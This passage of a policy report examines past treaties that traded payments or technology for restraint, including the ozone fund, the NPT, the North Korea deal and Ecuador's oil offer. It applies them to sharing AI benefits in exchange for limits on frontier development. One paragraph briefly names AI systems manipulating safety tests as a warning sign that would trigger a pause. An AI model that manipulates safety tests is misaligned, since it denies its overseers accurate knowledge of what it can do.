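The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries another reason to join, besides the fund. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed not to import refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from non-members.

In the ten-country treaty described earlier, an eleventh country has no reason to join because the others will cooperate without it. A trade ban would give it one, because each new member takes away another market from the countries still outside. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, calls participation a strategic complement when it becomes more attractive as others join.

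Suppose giving up CFCs would cost $100 million for an exporting country and the same for a country that sells mostly at home. The exporter earns $8 million a year in profit from selling refrigerators to treaty members, while the other country earns $1 million. If they stayed out of the treaty, a trade ban would end those sales permanently. At a 5% discount rate, that would cost the exporter $160 million and the other country $20 million. The ban alone gives the exporter enough reason to join, but the other country needs a further $80 million, which a fund can supply.

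China resembled the exporter in this example more closely than India did. Its larger manufacturers wanted to stay competitive abroad, and its environmental agency expected to gain authority and training by administering the fund's projects. India exported little, and two-thirds of the chemicals' users there were small or informal businesses scattered across the country. Indian officials also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes, so they pushed for technology transfer as well as money.

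Pfluger concludes that side payments were the main reason both countries joined, although the threat of sanctions also mattered, especially to India. The timing supports this, because the 1987 text already contained the trade ban, yet both countries stayed out until members created the fund. But the ban was only starting to take effect in 1990, so the threat was growing when members offered the money. China's refusal is also weak evidence that it needed the money, because a country that would eventually join anyway can still hold out for payment.

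India's early receipts further complicate the case for the fund. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had expected $2 billion and received just over $10 million. Two years later, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, the estimated cost had fallen to $1.6 billion, but the fund had approved only $24 million and paid $18 million. The treaty did not restrict India's CFC consumption until July 1999, so most of the expense was still to come, and India had an interest in making the estimate high. Even so, India stayed in the treaty after receiving about 1% of what it had asked for, so it probably had other reasons for staying.

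Substitutes helped as much as either inducement. DuPont and other producers had complained that alternatives would be costly and unrealistic, but they developed them fairly quickly. People could keep their refrigerators and did not care which coolant was inside. The fund has approved an average of about $125 million a year. That was enough to help pay for new chemicals and machines, but it would never have persuaded countries to give up refrigeration.

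### A smaller budget for the next chemicals

The fund has never stopped paying, so nobody can observe what its recipients would do without it. Countries that have converted their factories would have little reason to return to CFCs, but they would be more likely to abandon limits on chemicals they still use. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled substances. By April 2026, 125 of the 144 countries eligible for support had ratified the amendment.

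In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, the smallest amount for any three-year period since 1991–1993, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the technical panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The budget covers 41% to 57% of that. Many delegates thought the sum too low, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

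According to the environmental group EIA, the United States argued during earlier talks that the previous budget was too high and that the fund would probably approve little more than half of it. Approvals in 2025 give this argument some support. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) puts them at $138.2 million, while the 2024–2026 budget allowed about $322 million a year. But many countries are only beginning their HFC plans, so the fund may need much more once they start converting factories.

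### Nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons

The idea of trading civilian nuclear technology for restraint dates from President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, which also inspired O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Countries that received reactors early on generally promised to use them peacefully, but most did not have to renounce nuclear weapons altogether.

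The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires all members except the five recognised nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons and let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no amount and does not oblige any particular country to supply a reactor. Help has come through agreements between governments and through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which relies on voluntary contributions.

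Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. They valued the bomb more than the civilian nuclear technology the treaty promised. Most other members had no weapons programme to give up, so their membership is weak evidence that the promise of technology persuaded states to forgo weapons.

Suppliers did not reliably deny nuclear assistance to countries that refused to join, either. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers used nuclear aid for strategic purposes, such as strengthening their allies, and very little evidence that they favoured countries with good non-proliferation records. If suppliers chose recipients mainly for strategic reasons, a government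 could not count on receiving a reactor in return for renouncing weapons.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Some governments used civilian assistance for weapons work. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test, but India kept the reactor. According to CFR, North Korean and South African scientists trained abroad under civilian programmes, and this training later helped their countries' weapons efforts.

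Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used his data on civilian agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Civilian training and equipment make a weapons programme cheaper, and a threatened government has more reason to start one.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972, which Fuhrmann's bilateral data had left out. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and reprocessing of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons. This result is a problem for the NPT because the agency provides that help as part of the treaty's central bargain. Neither analysis can fully rule out that governments already interested in weapons were more eager to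 ask for help. Few countries have pursued the bomb, so a handful of cases can also affect the results considerably.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2011 that civilian cooperation can slow a weapons programme in a developing country. His main case was Yugoslavia under Tito, where foreign contacts gave scientists more independence from the politicians who wanted a bomb. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues more broadly that a country with a nuclear energy programme attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions. Miller credits much of the restraint among these countries to governments that worked to prevent proliferation. His explanation fits the fact that most countries with power reactors have no nuclear weapons. It concerns compliance more than participation, since a country must already depend on foreign fuel or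 equipment before others can threaten to cut off the supply.

Security guarantees are a competing explanation for why some capable states gave up the bomb. In the 1970s South Korea was secretly working towards nuclear weapons and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States used both its military alliance with South Korea and the financing of South Korean reactors as leverage. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase the following year. American protection against North Korea was probably worth more to it than any reactor, but because the United States used both, their effects can't be separated in this case.

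The exchange is easier to see in agreements that name a supplier and a specific restriction. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make its own nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. The Emirates had no fuel plants to close, so the restriction was easy to accept. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) lists a "Gold Standard" cooperation agreement among several American proposals for limiting the spread of fuel-making plants.

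### The reactors promised to North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. The freeze covered a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a partly finished plant for separating plutonium, according to KEDO, the international consortium responsible for carrying out much of the deal.

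In return, KEDO would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were running. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, notes that North Korea was also promised better relations with Washington.

The agreement required different proof for different payments. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze while the oil arrived each year. Before KEDO delivered the key nuclear components that the reactors needed to work, North Korea had to satisfy the agency about how much material it had diverted in the past, including by opening all its nuclear facilities, as NTI explains.

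Construction ran so late that the first reactor, originally due in 2003, was unlikely to operate before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), an insider's account, reports that the project cost several billion dollars, but that virtually all of it went to factories in Japan and South Korea. An unfinished reactor produces no electricity, so this spending gave North Korea little that it would lose by breaking the agreement.

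In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and by the end of the month it had expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003.

The United States wanted to end the reactor project, but South Korea resisted, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and terminated the project on 31 May 2006, when it was 34.5% complete. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

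KEDO blamed North Korea for failing to take the steps it had promised. That is fair regarding the uranium programme and the missing disclosures, but the reactors were already years late when the crisis began. The oil and the inspections kept the plutonium facilities frozen for eight years, but North Korea had not dismantled them, so it could resume work soon after the oil stopped. The payments bought restraint at the sites inspectors could watch, while North Korea pursued another route to a bomb elsewhere.

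### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil underground

Ecuador made the most direct offer of restraint for money. At the UN General Assembly in 2007, President Rafael Correa proposed leaving 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The area has exceptionally rich wildlife and is home to indigenous groups that avoid outside contact. UNDP, which administered the initiative's trust fund, valued the oil at $7.2 billion in 2007 prices (UNDP 2013).

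Correa asked other countries for $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador would lose by leaving the oil in the ground, and Ecuador would bear the rest. The request came to about $4.30 a barrel. Ecuador estimated that leaving the oil unburned would avoid about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so contributors would pay about $9 a tonne. According to the Foreign Policy Association, Ecuador hoped to collect the money by 2023.

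The trust fund opened only in August 2010. Three years later it had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target, and Ecuador's negotiators had spent $7.3 million on the fundraising campaign. Amazon Watch reports another $116 million in pledges. Ecuadorian officials gave much larger totals, including $336.8 million in April 2013, according to Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013). Ecuador Times' *Yasuní initiative will be officially reverted* (2013) reports that the initiative had raised roughly $300 million, but it puts only about $13 million of that in a different category from the rest. That amount matches the trust fund's deposits. Even the highest total was less than a tenth of what Correa had requested.

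On 15 August 2013, Correa ended the initiative and asked the National Assembly to allow drilling. "We weren't asking for charity," he said (PBS, 2013), and he blamed the rest of the world for refusing to share responsibility. However, Amazon Watch reposted an account that preparations for drilling had long been under way. Prospective donors had reason to doubt Ecuador's commitment, although Ecuador also had reason to prepare in case the money didn't arrive.

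Free riding is probably the simplest explanation for the shortfall. No country had a duty to pay, and Ecuador could not withhold the climate benefit from countries that gave nothing. Its only threat was to drill, which would also destroy forest that most Ecuadorians wanted to protect.

Donors also faced the hold-up problem that restricted states face in the opening example. They would pay within a few years, while Ecuador had to leave the oil in the ground forever. Anyone could check whether Ecuador had drilled, but not whether a future government would drill when oil prices rose. Ecuador offered contributors certificates that it would redeem if it broke the promise. Because it had defaulted on foreign bonds in December 2008, these certificates were worth less than their face value.

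Ecuador began pumping oil from the area in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of voters chose to stop, with no international payment on offer.

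## What separated the promises that worked from those that failed

Ecuador asked other countries to pay for its restraint and got almost nothing, while developing countries made much the same demand in the ozone talks and won a fund that still pays out. The table compares these two bargains with the others. A "capable state" is one that could carry out the restricted activity on a large scale.

| Case | Who bore the limit | Who was promised the benefit | Form | Promised and paid | Could members exclude outsiders? | Terms reopened? | Did capable states join? |
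|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Mining states and their companies | All members, especially developing ones | Royalties, technology, a shared mining company | Royalty of 5–12% in 1982, no fixed rate since 1994; nothing shared out | From secure title, not from navigation | Yes, in 1994, before any mining | Most did after 1994, but not the US |
| Crop seeds | Countries opening public collections | Mainly farmers in developing countries | Grants funded by seed sales | 0.77% of some products' sales; $824,680 from users by May 2025 | Hardly | Talks since 2013, no agreement | Mostly |
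| Wild species | Biodiverse countries, loosely | The country supplying the material | Negotiated payments, training | No set amount; few royalties | From samples, not from substitutes | Rules added in 2010 | Most, but not the US |
| Cali Fund | Nobody | Developing countries, indigenous peoples and local communities | Share of company profit or revenue | $1 billion a year mentioned; $7,085 by October 2026 | No | Under review | Companies choose whether to pay |
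| Pandemic flu | Countries sharing viruses | Countries short of vaccine | Yearly payments, reserved vaccine | $28 million a year; $350 million received by 2026, vaccine promise untested | From virus material | No major change | Not a treaty; over 100 users signed contracts |
| Ozone | Makers and users of the chemicals | Developing members | Extra cost of converting | $4.38 billion approved by 2025 | Yes, from trade | Yes, in 1990 and often since | Yes |
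| Nuclear weapons | States without the bomb | All members | Civilian nuclear technology | No set amount; help varied | Not reliably | No | Most, but not India, Pakistan or Israel |
| North Korea, 1994 | North Korea | North Korea | Oil and two reactors | Oil until 2002; reactors 34.5% complete | Not relevant | Collapsed in 2002–2003 | Yes, then abandoned it |
| Ecuador's oil | Ecuador | Ecuador | Cash | $3.6 billion requested; $13.3 million in the trust fund | No | Ecuador withdrew in 2013 | Few donors paid |

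### Paying the states that give something up

The ozone fund paid the countries whose factories had to change. The 1982 seabed terms restricted American, British and German companies, but promised the money mainly to countries with no mining to restrict.

Ecuador does not fit this explanation well, because its deal failed even though it would have borne the whole limit and received the whole payment. But contributions to its fund were voluntary, whereas the ozone treaty assigned each developed country a share of the bill. A costly limit therefore seems to require both compensation for the state that bears it and someone obliged to provide that compensation. The compensation need not be cash, as South Korea's alliance with the United States suggests.

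### Covering a known cost while the state is paying it

An accountant can check what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, and the ozone fund pays while the work goes on. If a country's conversion cost $100 million, five yearly instalments of $20 million would cover it, apart from some interest. If the donors stopped paying halfway, the country could stop converting too, and would have lost little.

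With the delay and doubt assumed in the opening example, a single later payment would have to be about $326 million to be worth $100 million today. A profit share is even harder to value because nobody knows what the profit will be.

The Plant Treaty seems to contradict this, since it promised a share of uncertain later sales and still has 155 members. But joining required little of them, and their breeders could order seeds immediately. *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind* describes a similar early benefit in seabed exploration, where contractors must offer training to people from developing countries long before anyone sells metal. The paper also found that contractors had released very little environmental data, so even this early benefit fell short.

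North Korea's freeze held while the oil arrived, but the far more valuable reactors were still unfinished when the deal collapsed.

### Making it costly to stay out

The ozone treaty's trade ban threatened outsiders' exports, whereas the United States could stay out of the seabed treaty and lose little.

Threats to ban trade often fail because a ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty (trade leakage) and undone part of the members' cuts.

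Even so, the ban alone did not bring in China and India. Barrett's account of fairness helps explain why. A country that would lose by joining, even after counting the environmental gain, is not free riding, and punishing it for staying out looks like bullying. Once a fund covers its costs, the country has a much weaker excuse for staying out.

Barrett also makes the stronger claim that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation countries can sustain when they must enforce the agreement themselves. Sælen's review of models is more favourable to payments, at least among countries that differ from one another. The ozone case cannot settle this disagreement, because China and India were offered the money and faced the threat at the same time. None of the nine cases tests a well-funded treaty that imposed no penalty on outsiders.

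### Collecting money without tracing who used what

Under the Plant Treaty, someone has to trace a seed through years of breeding to find out who owes money. The flu companies' yearly contributions don't require this and have raised far more money.

The Cali Fund also dropped tracing, yet it is nearly empty. Juliette Landry of IDDRI told AFP (via The Straits Times) that the small amount collected so far cannot by itself show whether the fund has succeeded or failed. That is fair for a fund less than two years old. But its slow start is harder to excuse than that of the Plant Treaty's fund, which had to wait for breeders to develop new varieties, because the Cali Fund seeks a share of profits companies already make.

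The flu framework can withhold virus material that vaccine makers need, but the Cali Fund has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay. Dropping the tracing requirement makes a payment easier to calculate, but companies still need a reason to pay it. Requiring tracing does little harm where tracing is easy, as with South African rooibos.

### Reopening the terms

Negotiators made concessions to countries that had not yet joined a treaty and whose participation they needed. China and India won the ozone fund this way, and Britain and Germany won an end to the ceiling on seabed production. Developing countries that had already joined the seabed treaty had much less leverage.

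The Kyoto Protocol followed the same pattern. After the United States announced it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of joining. Barrett concludes that this raised participation but reduced what the agreement achieved.

A country that accepts a limit early should therefore expect worse treatment later, once it has less to withhold. The ozone fund fits this prediction poorly, because donors have kept paying for 35 years, long after many recipients converted their first factories. Donors probably kept paying because the treaty kept adding chemicals, so they still needed the recipients' cooperation. The smaller budget for 2027–2029 may mean that donors now feel less pressure, but they also had unspent money from earlier years.

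### Who joined for a share of the profits

Countries with little to give up joined the seabed regime first. Most industrialised countries waited until the 1994 Agreement had reduced their obligations, and the United States has never joined.

The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Most developed countries joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the Plant Treaty's members include the United States and the main European seed producers. But neither treaty required them to stop a profitable activity, and their companies could avoid most of the payments. Capable states seem to have joined when the burden was light, either from the start or because negotiators had reduced it.

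Studies of larger numbers of treaties appear more encouraging. *The Participation Dilemma*, by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, surveys statistical research on why countries ratify environmental agreements. It reports that strict obligations tend to discourage ratification, while financial or technical assistance encourages it. One analysis it covers includes 220 treaties and 162 countries. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, which examines more than 200 global treaties, also finds that assistance substantially increases participation. It disagrees about strictness, finding that more specific obligations have only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

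The result for assistance is probably sound, but it is weak evidence about states capable of breaking the limit. Suppose a fund makes 150 countries with little to give up 20 percentage points more likely to join, but has no effect on five countries that could break the limit. The average likelihood of joining across all 155 rises by about 19 points, even though the five that matter most are no more likely to join. Assistance is also a broader category than a profit share, because it includes grants and training that governments provide whether or not anyone makes a profit.

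### How much nine cases can prove

Nine cases can cover at most nine of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no factors. The ozone treaty had nearly every favourable feature, so its success doesn't show which ones were necessary. It also had advantages that didn't come from its design. Barrett points out that ozone loss harms every country, that substitutes cost little compared with the deaths from skin cancer they prevent, and that the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. With those advantages, a less generous treaty might have worked too.

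The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Bellelli and colleagues note that researchers have identified more than 3,000 international environmental agreements, and that most cooperation is regional or between two countries. If one country successfully paid a neighbour to clean up a river, the deal would probably not appear in a table like this one. States are also substantially more likely to ratify regional agreements, so looking at global treaties may make such bargains seem harder than they usually are. But offers that collapsed before anyone drafted a treaty are missing too, which could make bargains seem easier.

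The United States accounts for much of the pattern. It is not a party to the seabed, biodiversity or high seas agreements, and its Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. Bellelli and colleagues report that countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority are less likely to ratify. American absence may therefore partly reflect domestic procedure rather than the terms on offer. But that procedure cannot explain why Britain and West Germany also refused to sign the seabed agreement in 1982.

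Several of the treaties were also packages, as the seabed convention was, so a ratification does not reveal which part persuaded a government.

The most serious limitation is that the evidence is indirect, because none of the nine cases paid a capable state a share of an activity's profits for giving up that activity. The seabed, seed and species regimes were meant to share a resource that people would keep using, so more mining or more seed sales would have produced more money to divide. A treaty that restrains an activity may shrink the profits it promises to share. The nuclear, ozone and Ecuadorian bargains aimed mainly at restraint, but they offered technology or compensation instead of a share of profits.

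### The case that the shares bought legitimacy

The main achievement of these promises was arguably broad participation rather than the money they paid. The seabed authority had 172 members by its July 2026 assembly, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026). This makes its contracts valuable, because nearly every government recognises them. Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts 31 exploration contracts with 21 contractors, who accepted the Authority's terms although the United States offers another route. The treaty also gives countries with no mining industry a say in whether mining should happen at all, and more than 40 governments now oppose it until scientists know more about the risks.

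Legitimacy can also make a limit easier to enforce. Barrett warns that harsh trade penalties used to enforce an unfair climate agreement would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that a small group was discussing a problem that affected everyone. On this view, a share for countries with little to give up is worth providing even if it doesn't change their own AI development, because it makes them more likely to accept the rules and help isolate a state that breaks them.

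The seabed history supports only part of this argument. Jaeckel and colleagues credit the 1994 Agreement with securing almost universal support for the Convention, but the same agreement weakened the provisions on sharing benefits. If the promised share had made the treaty acceptable, weakening it should have reduced support. Perhaps the principle of common heritage, a vote and light obligations were enough to win states' support.

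The weapons treaties raise similar doubts. Wasil and colleagues treat help with peaceful chemistry as an incentive to join the chemical weapons ban, which has 193 members. But the biological weapons ban has 187 members and a support unit of three people. The comparison is imperfect because the biological weapons ban has no inspections, which makes it easier to join. Still, it suggests that a treaty can attract nearly every country without an organisation able to deliver much help.

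Wide membership also has drawbacks. Barrett observes that when negotiators insist on terms every country will accept, free riding can take the form of commitments that are too weak. The Authority's members ended their 2026 assembly without agreeing on mining rules, and their near-universal membership did not stop the United States from considering mining applications itself.

The legitimacy argument best supports including countries that could never break the limit themselves. It is a much weaker reason for a state that could break it to accept a burdensome limit. The argument also depends on members continuing to believe the promise, and the Plant Treaty's payment record had damaged their trust by the time of the Lima talks.

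## What different states would require to accept AI limits

AI proposals would have to use a share of profits to pay capable states for restraint, which none of the nine earlier bargains did. The price would depend on how much AI a country has or hopes to build.

### The two frontier states

A development limit would slow the growth of an industry that matters to the economies and armed forces of both the United States and China. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump was not interested and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". They attribute China's reaction partly to its fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy.

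The United States and China can offer each other restraint in AI development, which would be more useful to both than a share of AI profits. No other country could afford to compensate the United States for its AI industry, and Congress would be very reluctant to send China large sums. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that slowing down is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

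Wagman proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or becoming better at manipulating safety tests. When the signs appeared, both sides would pause specified work. This would make the agreement easier to sign, because the limit might not take effect for years. But whichever country was ahead when a warning sign appeared would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

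Domestic opposition to data centres could make a limit easier for the United States to accept. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) cites a poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building them. Local resistance blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. García Herrero nevertheless concludes that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down.

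### A race between a leader and a laggard

An example shows when a promised share could still decide whether a state accepts limits. A leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 100, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the laggard 30%. The race also carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 200, an expected loss of 20 each. Racing is therefore worth 30 − 20 = 10 to the laggard and 70 − 20 = 50 to the leader.

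Under a limit, nobody races and there is no disaster. The leader earns 80 from the AI that is still permitted and pays the laggard a share. If the laggard were certain of being paid, it would accept 10, leaving the leader with 70.

If the laggard thinks payment is 40% likely, it needs a promise of 25, because 40% of 25 is 10. The leader keeps 55, which is better than the 50 it expects from racing. If the laggard thinks payment is 25% likely, it needs a promise of 40. The leader would then keep only 40, so it prefers to race. The deal fails once the laggard's confidence falls below one in three, even though both sides would gain from any reliable payment between 10 and 30.

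This calculation assumes that the leader will pay what it promises. A leader that expected to break its word three times out of four could promise 40, expect to pay 10 on average, and be willing to sign. The laggard's doubts are therefore the greatest obstacle to a deal when the leader is honest but cannot prove it.

The example leaves out several things that would matter in a real negotiation:

- The laggard could sign, take the money and continue in secret.
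- Its chance of winning would shrink during years of restraint, so the leader could later offer it less.
- The two governments might disagree about the danger, or about how much of it the limit would remove.
- The laggard might fear the power that the leader gains from permitted AI, even if it receives its share.
- Other countries could continue their own programmes, or enjoy the added safety without paying for it.
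- The companies that would lose business might block the deal at home.

Most of these omissions make agreement look easier than it would be, but one makes it look harder. The laggard in the example earns nothing from permitted AI except its share, while a real laggard would have its own AI companies, which could keep selling whatever the limit allowed.

### Countries that supply chips and machines

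Taiwan and the Netherlands can decide whether a limit works without being at the frontier, because others cannot easily replace Taiwan's chip factories or the Netherlands' lithography machines. A cap on training would cost these countries sales, and a ban on exports to non-members would cost them more.

These losses are easier to compensate than the loss of a possible AI industry, because a supplier can point to past orders. If a limit cut a country's yearly profit from chip equipment from $10 billion to $7 billion, members could make up the $3 billion with cash or guaranteed purchases for permitted uses. They could pay as the losses occurred, which is how the ozone fund kept its recipients' trust. Suppliers would also keep their bargaining power for longer than a country that dismantled its AI programme, because members would need them to keep refusing sales every year.

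The existing proposals do little to reward this contribution. Hausenloy and colleagues would require members to stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Yet they would share the benefits equitably among members, with no additional payment for those whose companies lose sales.

Semiconductor suppliers have more leverage over China than over the United States. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts China's exposure to supply disruptions at 2.7 times that of the United States. The estimate covers each country's whole economy, so it is only a rough guide to how much a chip embargo would hold back Chinese AI.

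Suppliers would also want protection from retaliation. Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. If asked to stop selling machines to China, the Dutch government would need some assurance that its partners would share the cost of a similar response. Protection from China probably matters more to Taiwan than any sum of money. Taiwan may also fear that other countries would have less reason to defend it if they needed fewer of its chips.

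Countries that chips pass through also need an incentive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A fund could cover the known cost of better customs inspections, but some firms and officials in a transit country may earn more from smuggling than from stopping it.

### Countries building their own AI industries

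Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies are trying to reach the frontier. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) also name India as a country developing significant AI capabilities. A limit would deprive such a country of the chance to build a successful industry. If its government saw a 10% chance of an industry that earns $20 billion a year, it would value the loss at $2 billion a year, even if the country had earned almost nothing from AI so far.

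The design of the limit could change that figure greatly. If a cap stopped the frontier states at today's level but let others catch up, countries that are behind would benefit. The proposals with a cap of 10^24 operations would do the opposite, because newcomers would have to stop below a level that leading companies have already passed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would preserve access to current AI applications, but a country that uses a foreign application does not own the model behind it.

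Money could replace the income that countries like France and India would lose, but not the independence their governments want. They would probably ask for the weights of an existing frontier model, enough computing power to adapt and run it, and a vote on when to raise or lower the cap on AI development. Frontier states would find these requests harder to grant than cash, because they could not take back the weights and might be outvoted.

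Countries with AI ambitions are also the most likely to overstate them. Nobody can check whether a country's chance of success is 10% or 2%, but if success would be worth $20 billion a year, the difference is worth $1.6 billion a year. Lost orders and cancelled construction contracts would be easier to verify than a lost chance of success, but paying only for those would leave out most of what the country thinks it is giving up.

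### Countries with no AI programme to restrain

Most of the remaining countries would give up almost nothing now by accepting a cap on frontier training. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, but that these governments can still help businesses adopt AI.

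Free access to AI would be less useful to low-income countries than it sounds. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people there use the internet, and that many AI systems work poorly outside the Western settings that supplied their training data. Electricity, internet connections, training and local-language data would often help more than a subscription to a better model. Many of these countries' governments also want a say in rules that others currently write for them.

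A modest share could supply much of this. Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure and AI tools for development goals low-risk forms of sharing, which interested donors could begin immediately without asking recipients to accept AI limits. The moral arguments for sharing are also strong here. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that their human rights argument weakens once people can meet their basic needs, so it applies most clearly to the poorest countries. But a government that thinks its people are owed the money may not see it as a reason to accept anything in return.

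These countries could still undermine a limit by hosting AI developers that want to escape it, who could look for a willing host as seabed miners looked for sponsors. If an agreement paid each of 100 countries $20 million a year, and a developer offered one of them $100 million a year to host an unregulated data centre, matching that offer for every country would cost $10 billion a year. Stopping the chips from arriving would almost certainly be cheaper, so sharing benefits would work better alongside hardware controls than as a substitute for them.

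### How AI differs from minerals and genes

States promised royalties from seabed mining waited decades for them, but an AI company could give a new member access to its systems on the day it joined. The member would then have much less reason to discount the benefit for delay. However, the provider could withdraw access just as quickly, so the member would depend on the provider's continued goodwill, whereas a country that had spent a royalty payment would keep what it had bought.

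The other large difference is that a rival's military use of AI could threaten a country's survival, which a rival's share of nickel or seed genes usually does not. A cash transfer would not protect a government that fears a rival's AI-guided weapons. That government would need matching restrictions on the rival, defences of its own or a reliable ally. American protection may have helped persuade South Korea to give up nuclear weapons, but nobody could credibly guarantee China's security against the United States, or American security against China.

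Governments have made only slight progress on military restraint. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that people should take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work. Even if well enforced, such a rule would leave both countries free to build more capable military systems.

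Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give outsiders much of the benefit for free. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If a limit froze the frontier but let open developers catch up to it, members' privileged access could lose most of its value within about a year. A limit that also stopped those developers would protect the benefit for longer, but it would have to cover many more projects.

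Falling costs have a similar effect. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI analysis of five tests of mathematics, science and games, in which the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered difficult science questions with 75% accuracy for about $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 each.

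At that rate, access that would cost a country $130 million this year would cost $10 million next year and less than $1 million the year after. A promise of access to today's models is worth far less to a state that can wait. A payment in dollars would not lose value this way. Negotiators could also promise access to whatever model is best each year, but a limit on development would reduce the difference between next year's best model and this year's.

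*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good reason to expect frontier companies to keep customers in an unrestricted market. It is less reassuring for an agreement that relies on withholding access, because a state outside the agreement benefits from falling prices whichever company it buys from.

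AI prices could fall more slowly under a treaty. Roodman and Bye note that prices fall about 75-fold a year soon after a new level of performance appears, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. A limit would delay new levels of performance, and restrictions on AI research would probably slow efficiency gains as well. The figures describe the cost of using AI, not training it, although better algorithms reduce both.

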